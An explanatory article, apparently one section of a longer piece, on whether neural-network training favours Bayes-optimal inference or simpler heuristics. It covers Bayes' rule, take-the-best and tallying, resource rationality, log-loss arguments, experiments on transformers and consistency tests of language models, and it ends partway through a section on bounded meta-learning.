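# Which reasoning strategies training selects in AI systems: optimal inference or cheaper heuristics

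## What are optimal inference and heuristics, and how can training choose between them?

Developers of modern AI systems train neural networks rather than writing down rules for reasoning. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training algorithm changes the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs score well on some measure. This measure usually depends only on the outputs, so networks that compute them in quite different ways can earn similar scores. One network might weigh all the evidence as probability theory prescribes, while another might use a rule of thumb that ignores most of the evidence but is right nearly as often.

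Since the 1950s, economists and psychologists have disagreed about how closely human judgement follows probability theory, and about whether departures from it are a defect. Most of the vocabulary for discussing optimal inference and heuristics comes from their work.

### Bayesian inference

The usual standard for optimal inference is Bayes' rule. *The roots of rationality*, by Bhui, Dorst and colleagues, describes Bayesian models as a long-standing normative standard for judgement under uncertainty, in perception and action as well as in deliberate thought. The rule starts with a prior, the probability of each hypothesis before the evidence arrives. It multiplies each prior by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the posterior.

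Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.8 or 0.2, and the two possibilities are equally likely. The coin comes up heads. Multiplying each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of heads under it gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for the first and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for the second. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.50, gives posterior probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The probability of heads on the next toss is the average of the two hypotheses' predictions weighted by these posteriors, which is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

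A predictor that averages over all hypotheses in this way is Bayes-optimal. For a given prior, no other predictor has a lower expected log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. A simpler predictor could adopt the likelier hypothesis after one head and forecast heads with probability 0.8. Its expected log loss on the next toss is about 0.667 in natural logarithms, against 0.627 for the Bayesian forecast. Log loss therefore distinguishes two predictors that have the same accuracy, since both would guess heads and be right 68% of the time.

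Priors matter more when they are lopsided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry retells a problem that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky put to several hundred people. In a city where 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue, a witness who is right 80% of the time identifies the cab in a night-time accident as Blue. Bayes' rule gives 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.17), or about 0.41, as the probability that it was Blue. The typical answer was 0.8, the witness's reliability with the prior left out. In the coin example the same omission would have done no harm, because there the priors were equal. (Some philosophers and psychologists dispute the textbook answer to the cab problem, partly because it takes for granted an unstated theory of how witnesses testify.)

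### Heuristics

A heuristic is a rule that uses only part of the available information or computation and still often gives a good answer. Two of the most studied are for choosing between two options using several yes/no cues. For example, a person might judge which of two cities is larger using cues such as whether each has a top-division football club. Take-the-best checks the cues from most to least reliable, stops at the first one on which the options differ, and picks the option with the "yes". Tallying ignores how reliable the cues are and picks the option with more yeses.

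If option A has only the first of three cues and option B has the other two, full weighting gives A the weight of the first cue and B the sum of the other two weights.

| Rule | Weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 | Weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full weighting | A (0.6 against 0.5) | B (0.4 against 0.5) |
| Take-the-best | A | A |
| Tallying | B | B |

The correct answer differs between the columns, but each heuristic gives the same answer in both because neither uses the sizes of the weights. With the first set of weights, the top cue outweighs the other two together, so take-the-best loses no accuracy by stopping there. With the second set, the two lesser cues together outweigh the top one, and tallying agrees with the full calculation. Researchers use the term ecological rationality for this fit between a heuristic and the environment in which someone uses it.

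The contrast between heuristics and Bayesian inference is therefore less sharp than it looks. Bhui and colleagues note that heuristics can amount to approximate Bayesian inference under extreme priors. Take-the-best suits a prior that one cue dominates, and tallying suits a prior that all cues are about equally good. Where one cue does dominate, a network that used take-the-best would be hard to fault, or to distinguish from a network that did the full Bayesian calculation.

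How much computation a heuristic saves also depends on whether one counts the work of setting it up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that take-the-best needs the cues in order of validity before it starts, and that finding and sorting those validities takes work. For a trained network, much of that work could happen during training, which would store the order in the weights. The rule would then take little computation to run, but learning it might still take a lot.

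### Bounded and resource rationality

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, introduced the term bounded rationality in the 1950s. He wanted to replace the perfectly informed maximiser of economic theory with an agent limited to the information and computing capacity that real organisms have. In chess, one of his examples, calculating the best move exactly would require evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe. Simon's alternative was satisficing, which means taking the first option found that meets a preset standard.

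The statistician Leonard Savage found the same difficulty within the theory of probability. Under the strict theory, a person who bets on a remote digit of pi should compute it, because its value follows logically from what the person already knows. Savage observed that this would be wasteful if the computation cost more than the prize. He suspected, but could not prove, that allowing for the cost of thinking within the theory would lead to paradox.

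Resource rationality is a later attempt to make such an allowance. Lieder (2020) defines it as reasoning by the strategies that make the best possible use of the mind's limited resources, and takes the mathematics from work on bounded optimality in artificial intelligence. Classical decision theory picks the action with the highest expected utility. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) the object of choice is instead a computation c, which has the value

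expected utility of the best action, as estimated by c − cost of c.

*Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (2023) applies the same subtraction to whole heuristics. The resource-rational heuristic is the one with the highest expected utility minus expected cost among all those a given brain can run. The cost includes both the resources the heuristic uses and how long it uses them.

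In an invented example of this objective, a right answer earns 1 point and each cue lookup subtracts a fixed penalty. Full weighting looks up three cues and is right 90% of the time, while take-the-best looks up one and is right 85% of the time. With a penalty of 0.01, full weighting averages 0.87 points and take-the-best 0.84. With a penalty of 0.05, take-the-best averages 0.80 and full weighting 0.75. The two methods tie at a penalty of 0.025, so which one is rational depends on the penalty.

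Resource rationality is stricter than Simon's satisficing, which needs only a threshold, because it requires an agent to have found the best trade-off available to it. Finding that trade-off also takes thought. Bhui and colleagues call this difficulty an infinite regress, because an agent must think about how much to think, and so on, until some inflexible core stops the process. They suggest that slower processes, such as evolution, may supply that core. In an AI system, training is the obvious candidate.

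### What training optimises

Large language models, the systems behind current chatbots, usually go through several stages of training with different objectives.

Pretraining uses a very large amount of text, mostly written by people. At each position, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training lowers the log loss on the token that follows. The network is therefore trained to predict the text as written, including its errors.

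Supervised fine-tuning typically keeps the same loss but uses a smaller set of examples that developers have chosen, such as questions paired with good answers. The model learns to imitate those answers, including whatever style of reasoning they show.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, each answer receives a numerical score called the reward, and training makes high-reward answers more probable. The reward may come from a second model fitted to human preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a program that checks the final answer, for instance against the known solution to a math problem. Training maximizes expected reward, often with an added term that keeps the model close to its starting point. If the program checks only the final answer, a lucky guess receives the same reward as a valid derivation.

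Training nearly always uses some form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates how a tiny change in each weight would alter the score, takes a small step in the improving direction, and repeats. In *Scheming AIs*, an analysis of which motives training might produce, Carlsmith (2023) stresses that SGD responds only to improvements that tiny changes can reach. It will not move toward a better way of reasoning that would require rebuilding the network from scratch. He adds that intuitions about what small steps can reach are unreliable in such high-dimensional spaces.

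### Three kinds of training pressure

Training pressure is anything in training that makes one way of computing an answer more likely to emerge than another. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described what they call the behavioral selection model in a December 2025 essay. They treat a trained system as driven by cognitive patterns, meaning computations inside the system that influence its actions. A pattern gains or loses influence depending on how well the behaviour it causes scores. The model also includes a prior, because some patterns are easier for a network to arrive at than others. Carlsmith had earlier made a similar distinction between "contributors to reward", properties that matter because they raise the score, and "extra criteria", which matter even when they do not raise it.

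The most direct pressure comes from the loss or reward, which favours whichever method is more accurate on the training tasks, and this may not be the more principled one. Carlsmith gives the example of a bond trader whose well-honed rules of thumb will often beat a colleague's explicit reasoning about every trade, but would work poorly in a market such as crypto. He expects varied environments to favour explicit reasoning and a narrow range of environments to favour local heuristics. Limits on model size also act through the loss or reward, because a method that uses fewer weights leaves more for other tasks, which improves performance on them.

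Developers can also penalize computation. For example, a model might solve problems either by a 2,000-token derivation that is right 95% of the time or by a 200-token rule of thumb that is right 80% of the time. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the derivation has the higher expected reward. If the reward also falls by 0.0001 for every token, the rule of thumb does better, with an expected reward of 0.78 against 0.75. This kind of length penalty builds the resource-rational objective into the reward. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes resource-rational analysis in the same way, with a utility function that explicitly penalizes the agent's use of cognitive resources. Developers of an AI system have to decide whether to include such a penalty and how large to make it, and a model trained without one has no direct incentive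 to be brief.

The architecture and the optimiser also have biases, which are not part of the reward. The best known is simplicity bias. When a network's weights are chosen at random, it is far more likely to compute a simple function than a complicated one. *Scheming AIs* describes work by Chris Mingard and collaborators suggesting that, at least in some settings, SGD behaves roughly as if it drew random networks from this distribution until one fitted the training data. If that is right, and two functions fit the data equally well and earn the same reward, but one is a hundred times more common among random networks, training should find the common one about a hundred times as often.

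*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) tests whether a preference for simple functions, rather than something else, explains why networks generalise well. In networks built from tanh units, a type of artificial neuron, a wider spread of initial weights weakens this preference, so experimenters can vary it directly. Networks with a weaker preference generalised significantly worse on simple targets. This is good evidence that the preference itself affects generalisation, though mostly for small networks on artificial problems. The experiment doesn't show how much of the preference comes from the architecture and how much from the path that training takes. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) treats these two sources as separate lines of research.

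"Simple" also has to be defined carefully. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a philosophical study of the idea of a universal prediction method, points out that every predictor corresponds to some measure of description length, and so has some simplicity bias. Saying that a predictor favors simplicity is therefore informative only if the measure is chosen independently of the predictor. A full Bayesian calculation might take only a few lines of code but be hard for a network to represent, while a long list of special cases might be easy to represent.

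Speed is harder to classify than simplicity, because Carlsmith allows that it could belong on either side of his distinction. Extra reasoning might lower the reward, or SGD might favour quick computations even at equal reward. In a standard language model, the calculation behind one token takes about the same time whether the method is crude or sophisticated, so the sophisticated method loses no reward for time. But the network has a fixed number of layers, and layers used for one calculation are not available for another. Those limits affect accuracy, and therefore reward. Written reasoning takes longer with every token, and a length penalty converts the extra time into lost reward. To show a true speed prior, training would have to arrive at the quicker of two methods more often even when both were equally accurate and there was no length penalty.

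Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, told Carlsmith that the distinction between reward and the optimiser's biases hardly matters. In his view, asking which model gets the highest reward with the biases held fixed is another way of asking which model the biases favour with the loss held fixed. Carlsmith was not convinced. He compares SGD to a house buyer who searches very hard for the lowest price but also has some poorly understood tastes. Carlsmith would predict the purchase by looking at prices. The distinction also matters in practice because a developer can quickly remove a length penalty, whereas a bias of the optimiser may be hard even to measure.

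Training may soon override a built-in bias if the reward distinguishes between the candidates. Carlsmith imagines a prior that favours one type of goal over another by 2^100 to 1. If each step of gradient descent at least halves the remaining possibilities, 100 steps are enough to cancel that advantage, and large training runs take many more. Carlsmith says his figures are made up, but Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, find a related pattern in actual networks, which switch from simple features to complex ones once there is enough data for the better predictions to outweigh the added complexity. Biases should matter most where data is scarce or where competing methods score the same.

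### The same outputs from different computations

Different methods often score the same, which makes it harder to find out what a network has learned. *Resource-rational analysis* (2019) opens with the remark that, in human cognition, infinitely many mechanisms can generate any given observation. In the coin example, the posterior for the 0.8 hypothesis after any series of tosses depends only on d, the number of heads minus the number of tails, and equals 4^d / (4^d + 1). One network could represent both hypotheses and update them after each toss. Another could keep a running count of d and look up the forecast in a memorised table. Their forecasts are identical on every sequence the table covers, so log loss cannot distinguish the two networks there.

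Economists make a weaker claim when they say that an agent behaves "as if" it were maximising something. Simon thought this left out what most needed explaining, the procedure. A trained network's procedure matters as soon as conditions change. If the table stops at d = 10, the second network has no entry for a run of eleven heads, while the first can still apply the same procedure. Similar differences appear in practice. *Scheming AIs* cites a 2019 result by McCoy and colleagues, who trained several copies of the language model BERT on the same dataset and found that they sometimes generalised very differently.

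## Why would training push a network towards Bayesian inference?

If each training sequence comes from a source drawn at random from some prior, the forecasts that minimize expected log loss are those of the Bayes-optimal predictor for that prior. This is true even if nobody gives the network the prior or a list of hypotheses. Log loss depends only on the forecasts, so it cannot distinguish between two networks that make the same forecasts through different internal computations.

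### The log-loss argument

The two coins from the earlier example, which land heads with probability 0.8 or 0.2, show why. Suppose a program generates 1,000 training sequences. For each one, it picks a coin at random, tosses it repeatedly, and records the tosses but not the choice of coin. About 500 sequences come from each coin. About 400 of the sequences from the 0.8 coin start with heads, and so do about 100 from the 0.2 coin. Among these 500 sequences that start with heads, the second toss is also heads in about 320 from the 0.8 coin and 20 from the 0.2 coin. That makes 340 out of 500, or 0.68, which is the forecast that Bayes' rule gives after one head. The program never applied Bayes' rule, but the frequencies match its forecast because the 0.8 coin produces four times as many of the sequences that start with heads.

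If a network reads one head and assigns probability q to a second head, its expected log loss is −0.68 ln q − 0.32 ln(1 − q). This loss is lowest at q = 0.68, so training pushes q towards 0.68 even though each target is either heads or tails.

*Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) and *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) both derive the general result. Let B be the Bayes-optimal forecast of the next token after some prefix, and Q the network's forecast.

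1. Many sources could have produced the prefix. Averaging their predictions, each weighted by its posterior, gives the actual distribution of the next token across training sequences with that prefix. This average is B.
2. For any token, −log Q = −log B + log(B/Q).
3. Averaged over tokens that follow the distribution B, the last term becomes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(B‖Q) = Σ B log(B/Q). It is zero when the two forecasts are identical and positive otherwise.

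Averaging over prefixes as well gives

expected log loss of the network = expected log loss of B + expected D(B‖Q).

Training cannot change the first term on the right, so any reduction in expected loss must come from moving the network's forecasts closer to B. In the coin example, the expected loss of the cruder 0.8 forecast is 0.040 higher than that of the Bayesian forecast, and this difference is D(B‖Q).

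### From perception tasks to language models

Before large language models existed, researchers had seen ordinary feedback produce something like probabilistic inference. Orhan and Ma (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback*, trained small networks on nine tasks from the psychology of perception, with only the right answer as feedback. In one task, the network had to estimate a quantity from two noisy cues. It trained on 50 examples, and the two cues were equally reliable in every one. On new pairs, where one cue could be up to five times stronger than the other, it gave more weight to the better cue, much as the optimal rule does, and its error was about 11% above the optimum. Reference models that ignored reliability did far worse on most of the tasks, so a simple rule of that kind could not have produced the results.

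Ortega and colleagues (2019) stated the connection generally for meta-learning, which means training a network across many tasks so that it can adapt to a new one. Aswadi and colleagues credit them with establishing that meta-learning on data of this kind is equivalent to Bayesian prediction. Mikulik and colleagues (2020) were among those who then found that trained sequence models approached the Bayesian forecast on controlled tasks. In this picture, the weights store what the tasks have in common, which amounts to the prior. The weights stay fixed when a new sequence arrives, so the network's internal activity has to track the evidence about that sequence.

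Some developers now use this deliberately. They choose a prior over datasets, generate artificial datasets from it, and train a transformer to predict the missing labels. TabPFN, a model for small tables of data, was built this way, and Aswadi and colleagues describe it as the state of the art for such tables.

Xie and colleagues (2021) extended the idea to language models. They treated pretraining text as a mixture of hidden Markov models, processes that move between unobserved states and emit a token from each. Each document has a hidden "concept" that determines which process generated it. A prompt with a few solved examples is then evidence about the concept, and in-context learning is inference from that evidence. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026), a philosophical study of the limits of Bayesian accounts of learning, points out that Xie and colleagues proved this only under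 certain assumptions, such as that the examples are enough to distinguish one concept from another. They did not prove that a language model does Bayesian inference on every prompt.

### How close trained transformers come

The argument shows that the Bayes-optimal forecast is the target of training, but doesn't guarantee that training reaches it. In October 2026, Feder and Urbanke measured how far trained networks were from that forecast, using artificial sources for which they could compute it. They drew new parameters for each training sequence, so a network could learn only what the sequences had in common. The networks were small, with at most 26 million weights.

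The simplest data source was a coin. One transformer was trained on coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins whose bias was drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Both were then tested on the same sequences from 0.2 and 0.8 coins. Over 256 predictions, the first transformer's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. Using the narrower prior gives a Bayesian predictor almost exactly the same advantage, 2.290 bits, and the two figures agree to well within the statistical error of 0.015.

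Their other sources were Markov chains, in which the next token depends only on the current one. In the product source, every token stands for a pair of values, each following its own chain. Each value has 8 possibilities, so there are 64 tokens. A predictor that uses the pairing has to learn only two 8 × 8 tables of transition probabilities instead of one 64 × 64 table. In the shared-base source, the probabilities after every token are distorted versions of one common distribution, so seeing what follows one token helps predict what follows another. A control source had the same form, but its common distribution was always uniform, which left nothing to infer. Finally, they trained networks on a mixture of all three, without labels identifying the source.

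The hardest product source hid which pair of values each token stood for. It had 16 tokens, one for each pairing of 2 possible first values with 8 possible second values, and every sequence used a new random table to assign tokens to pairs. An exact Bayesian calculation has to sum over 259,459,200 distinct tables. Feder and Urbanke scored predictors by regret, the extra loss per token compared with a predictor that has the true parameters. The regrets after 1,024 tokens were as follows.

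| Predictor | Regret (bits per token) |
|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal predictor | 0.038 |
| Eight-layer transformers (two runs) | 0.040 and 0.040 |
| Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairing | 0.124 |
| Two-layer transformers (two runs) | 0.143 and 0.134 |

The two-layer networks did slightly worse than a predictor that was optimal for a simpler world without pairs. The eight-layer networks had also trained on four times as many sequences, but when Feder and Urbanke gave a two-layer network the same number, its gap to the Bayes-optimal predictor fell only from 0.105 to 0.091 bits. Doubling the training of an eight-layer network cut its gap from 0.0057 to 0.0024 bits. The two-layer network seems to have reached the limit of its capacity.

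They also worked out how the Bayes-optimal predictor would respond in four further tests and compared the transformers with it, because predictors with similar average losses could still behave differently.

| Test | Quantity, in bits per token | From the Bayesian predictor | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled labels | regret after 1,024 tokens | 2.299 (long-run limit 2.237) | 2.309 |
| Changed source | extra regret when both chains change | 0.345 (twice the cost of one) | 0.350 |
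| Token not seen before | saving over a uniform forecast | 0.799 | 0.793 |
| Copying | saving from using the order of tokens | 0.262 | 0.263 |

The scrambled-label test permuted the 64 labels for a transformer trained on the visible pairing. A predictor that still assumes the old pairing can fit only two independent chains, so some loss remains however long the sequence is, with a theoretical limit of 2.237 bits. After 1,024 tokens, the Bayesian predictor's loss had fallen to 2.299 bits and the transformer's to nearly the same value, 2.309 bits.

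The second test replaced one or both chains partway through a sequence. Replacing both should increase the prediction loss twice as much as replacing one, and it did. This is weaker evidence than the other results because, as Feder and Urbanke note, any predictor that treats the two chains separately and in the same way would show the same doubling.

The third test examined the transformer's forecast when a token appears for the first time, with no record of what follows it. With a shared base, other tokens still provide information, and the transformer used it. On the control source they provide none, and its forecast was almost uniform. The fourth test measured how much copying helps, where copying means raising the probability of whatever followed the same token before. To isolate that benefit, the test used a second transformer trained on shuffled sequences, from which it could learn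 frequencies but not copying. Copying improved forecasts where it should according to the Bayesian calculation, and made them slightly worse where token order carried no information.

### How a network might compute the forecast

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers process each position separately. A Bayesian forecast can be split into a summary of the evidence and a function that turns the summary into probabilities. In Feder and Urbanke's account, the attention layers would find the relevant positions and accumulate the summary, and the feed-forward layers would learn the function.

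For a coin, the summary is the number of heads and tails. The function applied to these counts depends on the prior. After ten heads and no tails, a uniform prior over biases gives (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 0.92, as the probability of another head. The two-coin prior gives almost exactly 0.80, because neither coin has a higher bias. For a simple Markov chain, an attention layer can look up earlier occurrences of the current token and count what came next. The feed-forward layers then add one to each count and rescale, which gives the Bayesian forecast for a uniform prior.

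The hidden pairing takes more steps, because a network has to tally what follows each token and compare the tallies to work out which tokens share a value before it can make a forecast. The extra steps would explain why the network needs depth. They also fit the finding that the eight-layer networks' gap was around ten times larger after 256 tokens than after 1,024, because at 256 tokens many tables are still plausible and the sum over them matters most.

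Feder and Urbanke offer this as a hypothesis, since they did not inspect the networks' internals. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, examined the internal activity of a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-7B, as it read sequences of zeros and ones. They could recover the running count from this activity almost perfectly. When they transplanted the activity carrying the count from one sequence into another with a different count, it closed 85–88% of the gap between the model's forecasts for the two sequences. Transplanting random activity of the same size had no such effect. The model therefore uses the count, though it could be applying a cruder rule than Bayes' to it.

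### Why Bayesian prediction can favour simpler hypotheses

The rules of probability also lead the Bayes-optimal predictor to give more weight to simple explanations. Suppose a coin is either exactly fair or has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the two hypotheses have equal priors. The second hypothesis is more flexible and includes the fair coin as a special case. The sequence heads, tails, heads, tails has probability 1/16 (0.063) under the first hypothesis but only 1/30 (0.033) under the second, because the flexible hypothesis spreads its probability over many lopsided sequences that did not occur. Four heads in a row are more probable under the flexible hypothesis, at 0.2 compared with 0.063.

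*In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) tested for this preference in transformers. The researchers trained a network on sequences from a mixture of Markov chains in which the next token depended on either the last token or the last three. A three-token chain can reproduce any one-token chain exactly, so the network could have treated every sequence as coming from a three-token chain. After enough training, its predictions on new sequences matched those based on counts using one preceding token for one-token chains and three for three-token chains. Deora and colleagues explain this by the same trade-off between fit and flexibility.

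Here a network would prefer the simpler hypothesis just by predicting as well as possible, even if its architecture and optimiser had none of the simplicity bias described earlier. The two causes can be hard to tell apart. Deora and colleagues also gave GPT-4 examples that fitted both a simple rule (copy the first bit) and a complex one (take the majority of three other bits), and it consistently followed the simple rule. This result is harder to interpret because nobody can compute the Bayes-optimal answer for GPT-4's training data, so the preference may have come from the text, the architecture or later training.

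### What a transformer's predictions imply about its beliefs

Single forecasts are not enough to identify a network's prior and posterior, even if the forecasts match a Bayesian predictor's. Someone certain that a coin is fair will forecast heads with probability 0.5, and so will someone who thinks it equally likely that the coin lands heads 20% or 80% of the time.

The difference appears in longer forecasts. Aswadi and colleagues had a transformer generate many long continuations of the same prompt and computed the frequency of heads in each. Certainty about a fair coin would produce frequencies close to 0.5, while the two-coin belief would produce one cluster near 0.2 and another near 0.8. The distribution of these frequencies approximates the posterior that the model's predictions imply, or the prior if the prompt is empty.

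A transformer trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases passed this check. With no prompt, the recovered distribution was close to uniform, and after 32 tosses with 5 ones it was close to the exact posterior. The method also worked for networks trained on a handful of regression problems, as long as the prompt resembled the training data. On an unfamiliar prompt, the recovered posterior matched neither a predictor that had memorised the training problems nor one that had generalised to the wider family they came from. Aswadi and colleagues do not know whether the network departed from both predictors or the method failed. The method relies on mathematical conditions that nobody has been able to verify for a trained transformer.

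### What the argument leaves open

The log-loss result covers a network's forecasts but not the process that produces them. Feder and Urbanke acknowledge that agreement in loss does not establish that a network computes a posterior. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* adds that a network could predict like a Bayesian even if its training was not a Bayesian process. Whether gradient descent behaves like Bayesian updating over possible weights is a separate question, and the earlier work with random networks is more relevant to it.

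The result also holds only on average over the training distribution. If a kind of prefix makes up one in a million of those in training, an error that adds one bit of loss there raises the average loss by a millionth of a bit, so training puts little pressure on the network to correct it. Even a perfect imitation of the Bayes-optimal predictor can also do badly when the world changes. Suppose the 0.8 coin has been tossed 100 times, giving about 60 more heads than tails, and someone secretly swaps it for the 0.2 coin. A predictor that assumes one coin throughout needs roughly another 100 tosses before its forecast falls back to 0.5. A rule that follows the majority of the last ten tosses will usually switch after about six. The Bayesian predictor is optimal for its prior, which contained no swaps. A predictor whose prior allowed for swaps would adapt faster, but a network would learn it only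 if its training data contained them.

Capacity and optimisation also affect whether training produces Bayesian inference, as the two-layer networks showed. A network that cannot represent the Bayesian forecast learns something else, which may be a heuristic.

Language models are trained on human writing, which includes human mistakes. Suppose that 90 of every 100 web pages posing the cab problem answer it with the witness's reliability, 0.8, and the other 10 give the textbook answer, 0.41. The forecast with the lowest log loss then assigns a probability of 0.9 to the answer 0.8. A Bayes-optimal predictor of text would make the human mistake most of the time because it had correctly estimated what people write. It would change its forecast if the page began like a chapter on Bayes' theorem, since this is evidence about the writer. So pretraining pushes towards Bayesian inference about which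 text comes next, which can give a very different answer from Bayesian inference about the cab problem itself.

### Do language models pass Bayesian consistency tests?

Researchers cannot compare a language model's forecasts with the optimum directly, because nobody can write down the prior behind its training text. They can instead check for properties that Bayesian forecasts must have. Statisticians call data exchangeable when their order carries no information, as with tosses of one coin. A Bayesian predictor that treats data as exchangeable gives the same forecast for any ordering of the same observations. It also has the martingale property, which means that averaging over further data drawn from its own predictions leaves its forecast unchanged.

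In the two-coin example, the forecast after one head is 0.68. If an imagined next toss is heads, which has probability 0.68, the forecast rises to 0.765, and if it is tails, the forecast falls to 0.5. The average forecast is therefore 0.68 × 0.765 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.68, the same as before the imagined toss. A predictor whose forecast rose to 0.8 after an imagined head and fell to 0.5 after an imagined tail would average 0.704, so it would become more confident of heads on average without seeing any new data.

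Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied this test to Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models up to GPT-4. They gave each model a list of observations, let it generate more, and checked whether its average prediction drifted beyond the range expected of a Bayesian model. Given 50 coin tosses, most models passed when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 often did not. Failures were more common when the models generated 100. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on a text version about patients' symptoms. Falck and colleagues concluded that their results falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

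The long-sequence failures are the least convincing part of this evidence. As Falck and colleagues point out, a model that only approximates Bayesian inference may slip occasionally, and the slips accumulate. If the chance of a slip is 1% at each step, the chance of at least one is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. They therefore relied mainly on shorter continuations, but the bell-curve failures appeared in those too.

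It is also unclear which Bayesian predictor the models should resemble. Lists of numbers in real text often have trends, or are written by people trying to look random. A predictor with a prior fitted to such text would use the order of the numbers, and could fail the test while being perfectly Bayesian about text. The failures show that these models did not treat the data as exchangeable, as a statistician who knew how the lists were generated would. They don't refute the log-loss argument, which doesn't imply that the models would do so. But they are a reason not to trust a language model to fill in missing patients in a clinical trial, the example Falck and colleagues give.

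Chlon and colleagues accept that the models fail the exact test and ask how much the failure costs. Training penalises poor forecasts on the sequence as it appears, and does not directly penalise a model for forecasting differently under another ordering. They show that the expected excess loss from reading the data in one arbitrary order has two parts. One is the excess loss of a predictor that averages its forecasts over all orders, and the other is the penalty for not averaging. After 256 examples, the total for Qwen2.5 models was 0.011–0.020 bits per prediction with two symbols and 0.022–0.039 with four. (They mixed 1% of a uniform forecast into the models' probabilities before scoring.)

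Small samples are a better test than those figures, because with 256 examples almost any sensible predictor converges on the observed frequencies. After four examples with four possible symbols, the gap was 0.12–0.13 bits, even when averaged over the order of the examples. The models were still much closer to the Bayesian forecast than to raw frequencies, which give zero probability to any symbol that has not yet appeared. They were about as close to the rule that adds one to each count as to the Bayesian forecast. That rule is a simple heuristic, but it is also Bayesian for a uniform prior. The heuristic and optimal inference therefore coincide on this task, so we cannot tell from this comparison which one the models use.

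Order sensitivity can also increase a model's loss more on realistic tasks. When Chlon and colleagues shuffled the pieces of evidence supplied with 3,059 factual questions, averaging over orders improved Qwen2.5-7B's log loss by 0.15 bits per token. The improvement for Llama-3.1-8B was about a tenth as large.

Another test does not depend on exchangeability. If a forecaster gives probability 0.6 to a share price rising and 0.5 to it not rising, someone can sell it a one-dollar bet on each outcome at those prices. The seller collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whatever happens. This guaranteed profit is called a Dutch book, and probabilities that allow one are inconsistent under every prior. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked language models for forecasts about events built from stock returns and computed the largest guaranteed profit. They found substantial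 incoherence, which grew as the logical relations between events became richer. Adding irrelevant details to the prompt could increase the incoherence tenfold.

This is harder to justify than order sensitivity, since 0.6 and 0.5 are incompatible under any theory of how the data arose. But pretraining never directly required the two answers to agree, because they come from separate prompts and log loss scores each continuation against what the writer wrote. People also give incoherent answers when asked such questions one at a time, so a good predictor of their writing would reproduce some of that incoherence.

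## When is a heuristic the best a limited network can learn?

The two-layer transformers in Feder and Urbanke's tests stayed well short of the Bayes-optimal forecast even with extra training. Training still favors any reduction in loss that such a network can achieve, so if training works well, the network should end up near the best method it can implement. In some environments, that method is a familiar heuristic.

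### Prediction loss plus description length

Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022), in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, built the limit into the training objective. They trained a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running internal state, on many small decision problems. Training minimised

expected prediction loss + β × description length of the weights.

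The first term is the log loss of the network's forecasts, averaged over tasks from some environment. On its own, it pushes the network towards Bayesian prediction. The second term is the network's description length, which measures how much information it takes to store the network. Training gives each weight a probability distribution instead of one exact value, and the description length is the KL divergence of these distributions from a fixed prior. A weight that stays at its prior adds nothing to this term, while one that needs a precise and unusual value adds a lot. The prior favours zeros, so a heavy penalty on description length removes most of the network's connections.

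β has the same role as the penalty per cue lookup in the earlier example. When β is larger, training favors a shorter description even at a greater loss of accuracy.

This objective penalizes the storage a method needs, whereas the earlier examples of resource rationality penalized the computation needed to run it. Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) point out in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* that researchers can limit either one in a neural network. They can reduce storage by allowing fewer bits in the weights, and computation by using fewer hidden units, the intermediate numbers that the network computes. A method that needs little computation can still need a lot of storage, as a huge lookup table does.

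Finding the best trade-off also takes a lot of computation, as the regress described earlier suggests. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (2026) reports that one founder of this line of research eventually gave up on the approach for that reason. Binz and colleagues do the search during training, so their network can handle a new task without further optimisation.

### Two heuristics from one objective

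Each task in the 2022 simulations consisted of ten choices between two options with four numerical cues. After each choice, the network received feedback on which option was better. The importance of each cue stayed fixed within a task but changed between tasks. The network estimated four cue weights from the feedback so far, and a fixed formula used them to compute the probability that the first option was better. Weights such as (1, 0, 0, 0) amount to a single-cue rule, which is related to take-the-best, and weights such as (1, 1, 1, 1) amount to equal weighting, which is related to tallying.

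Binz and colleagues trained separate networks for three environments. In the first, the cues always appeared in order of importance, but a high value could be good or bad. In the second, high values were always good, but the order was arbitrary. The third had neither regularity. They measured how unequal the estimated weights were with the Gini coefficient, which, for four cues, is 0 when the weights are equal and 0.75 when one cue has all the weight. The penalised networks had β = 0.01.

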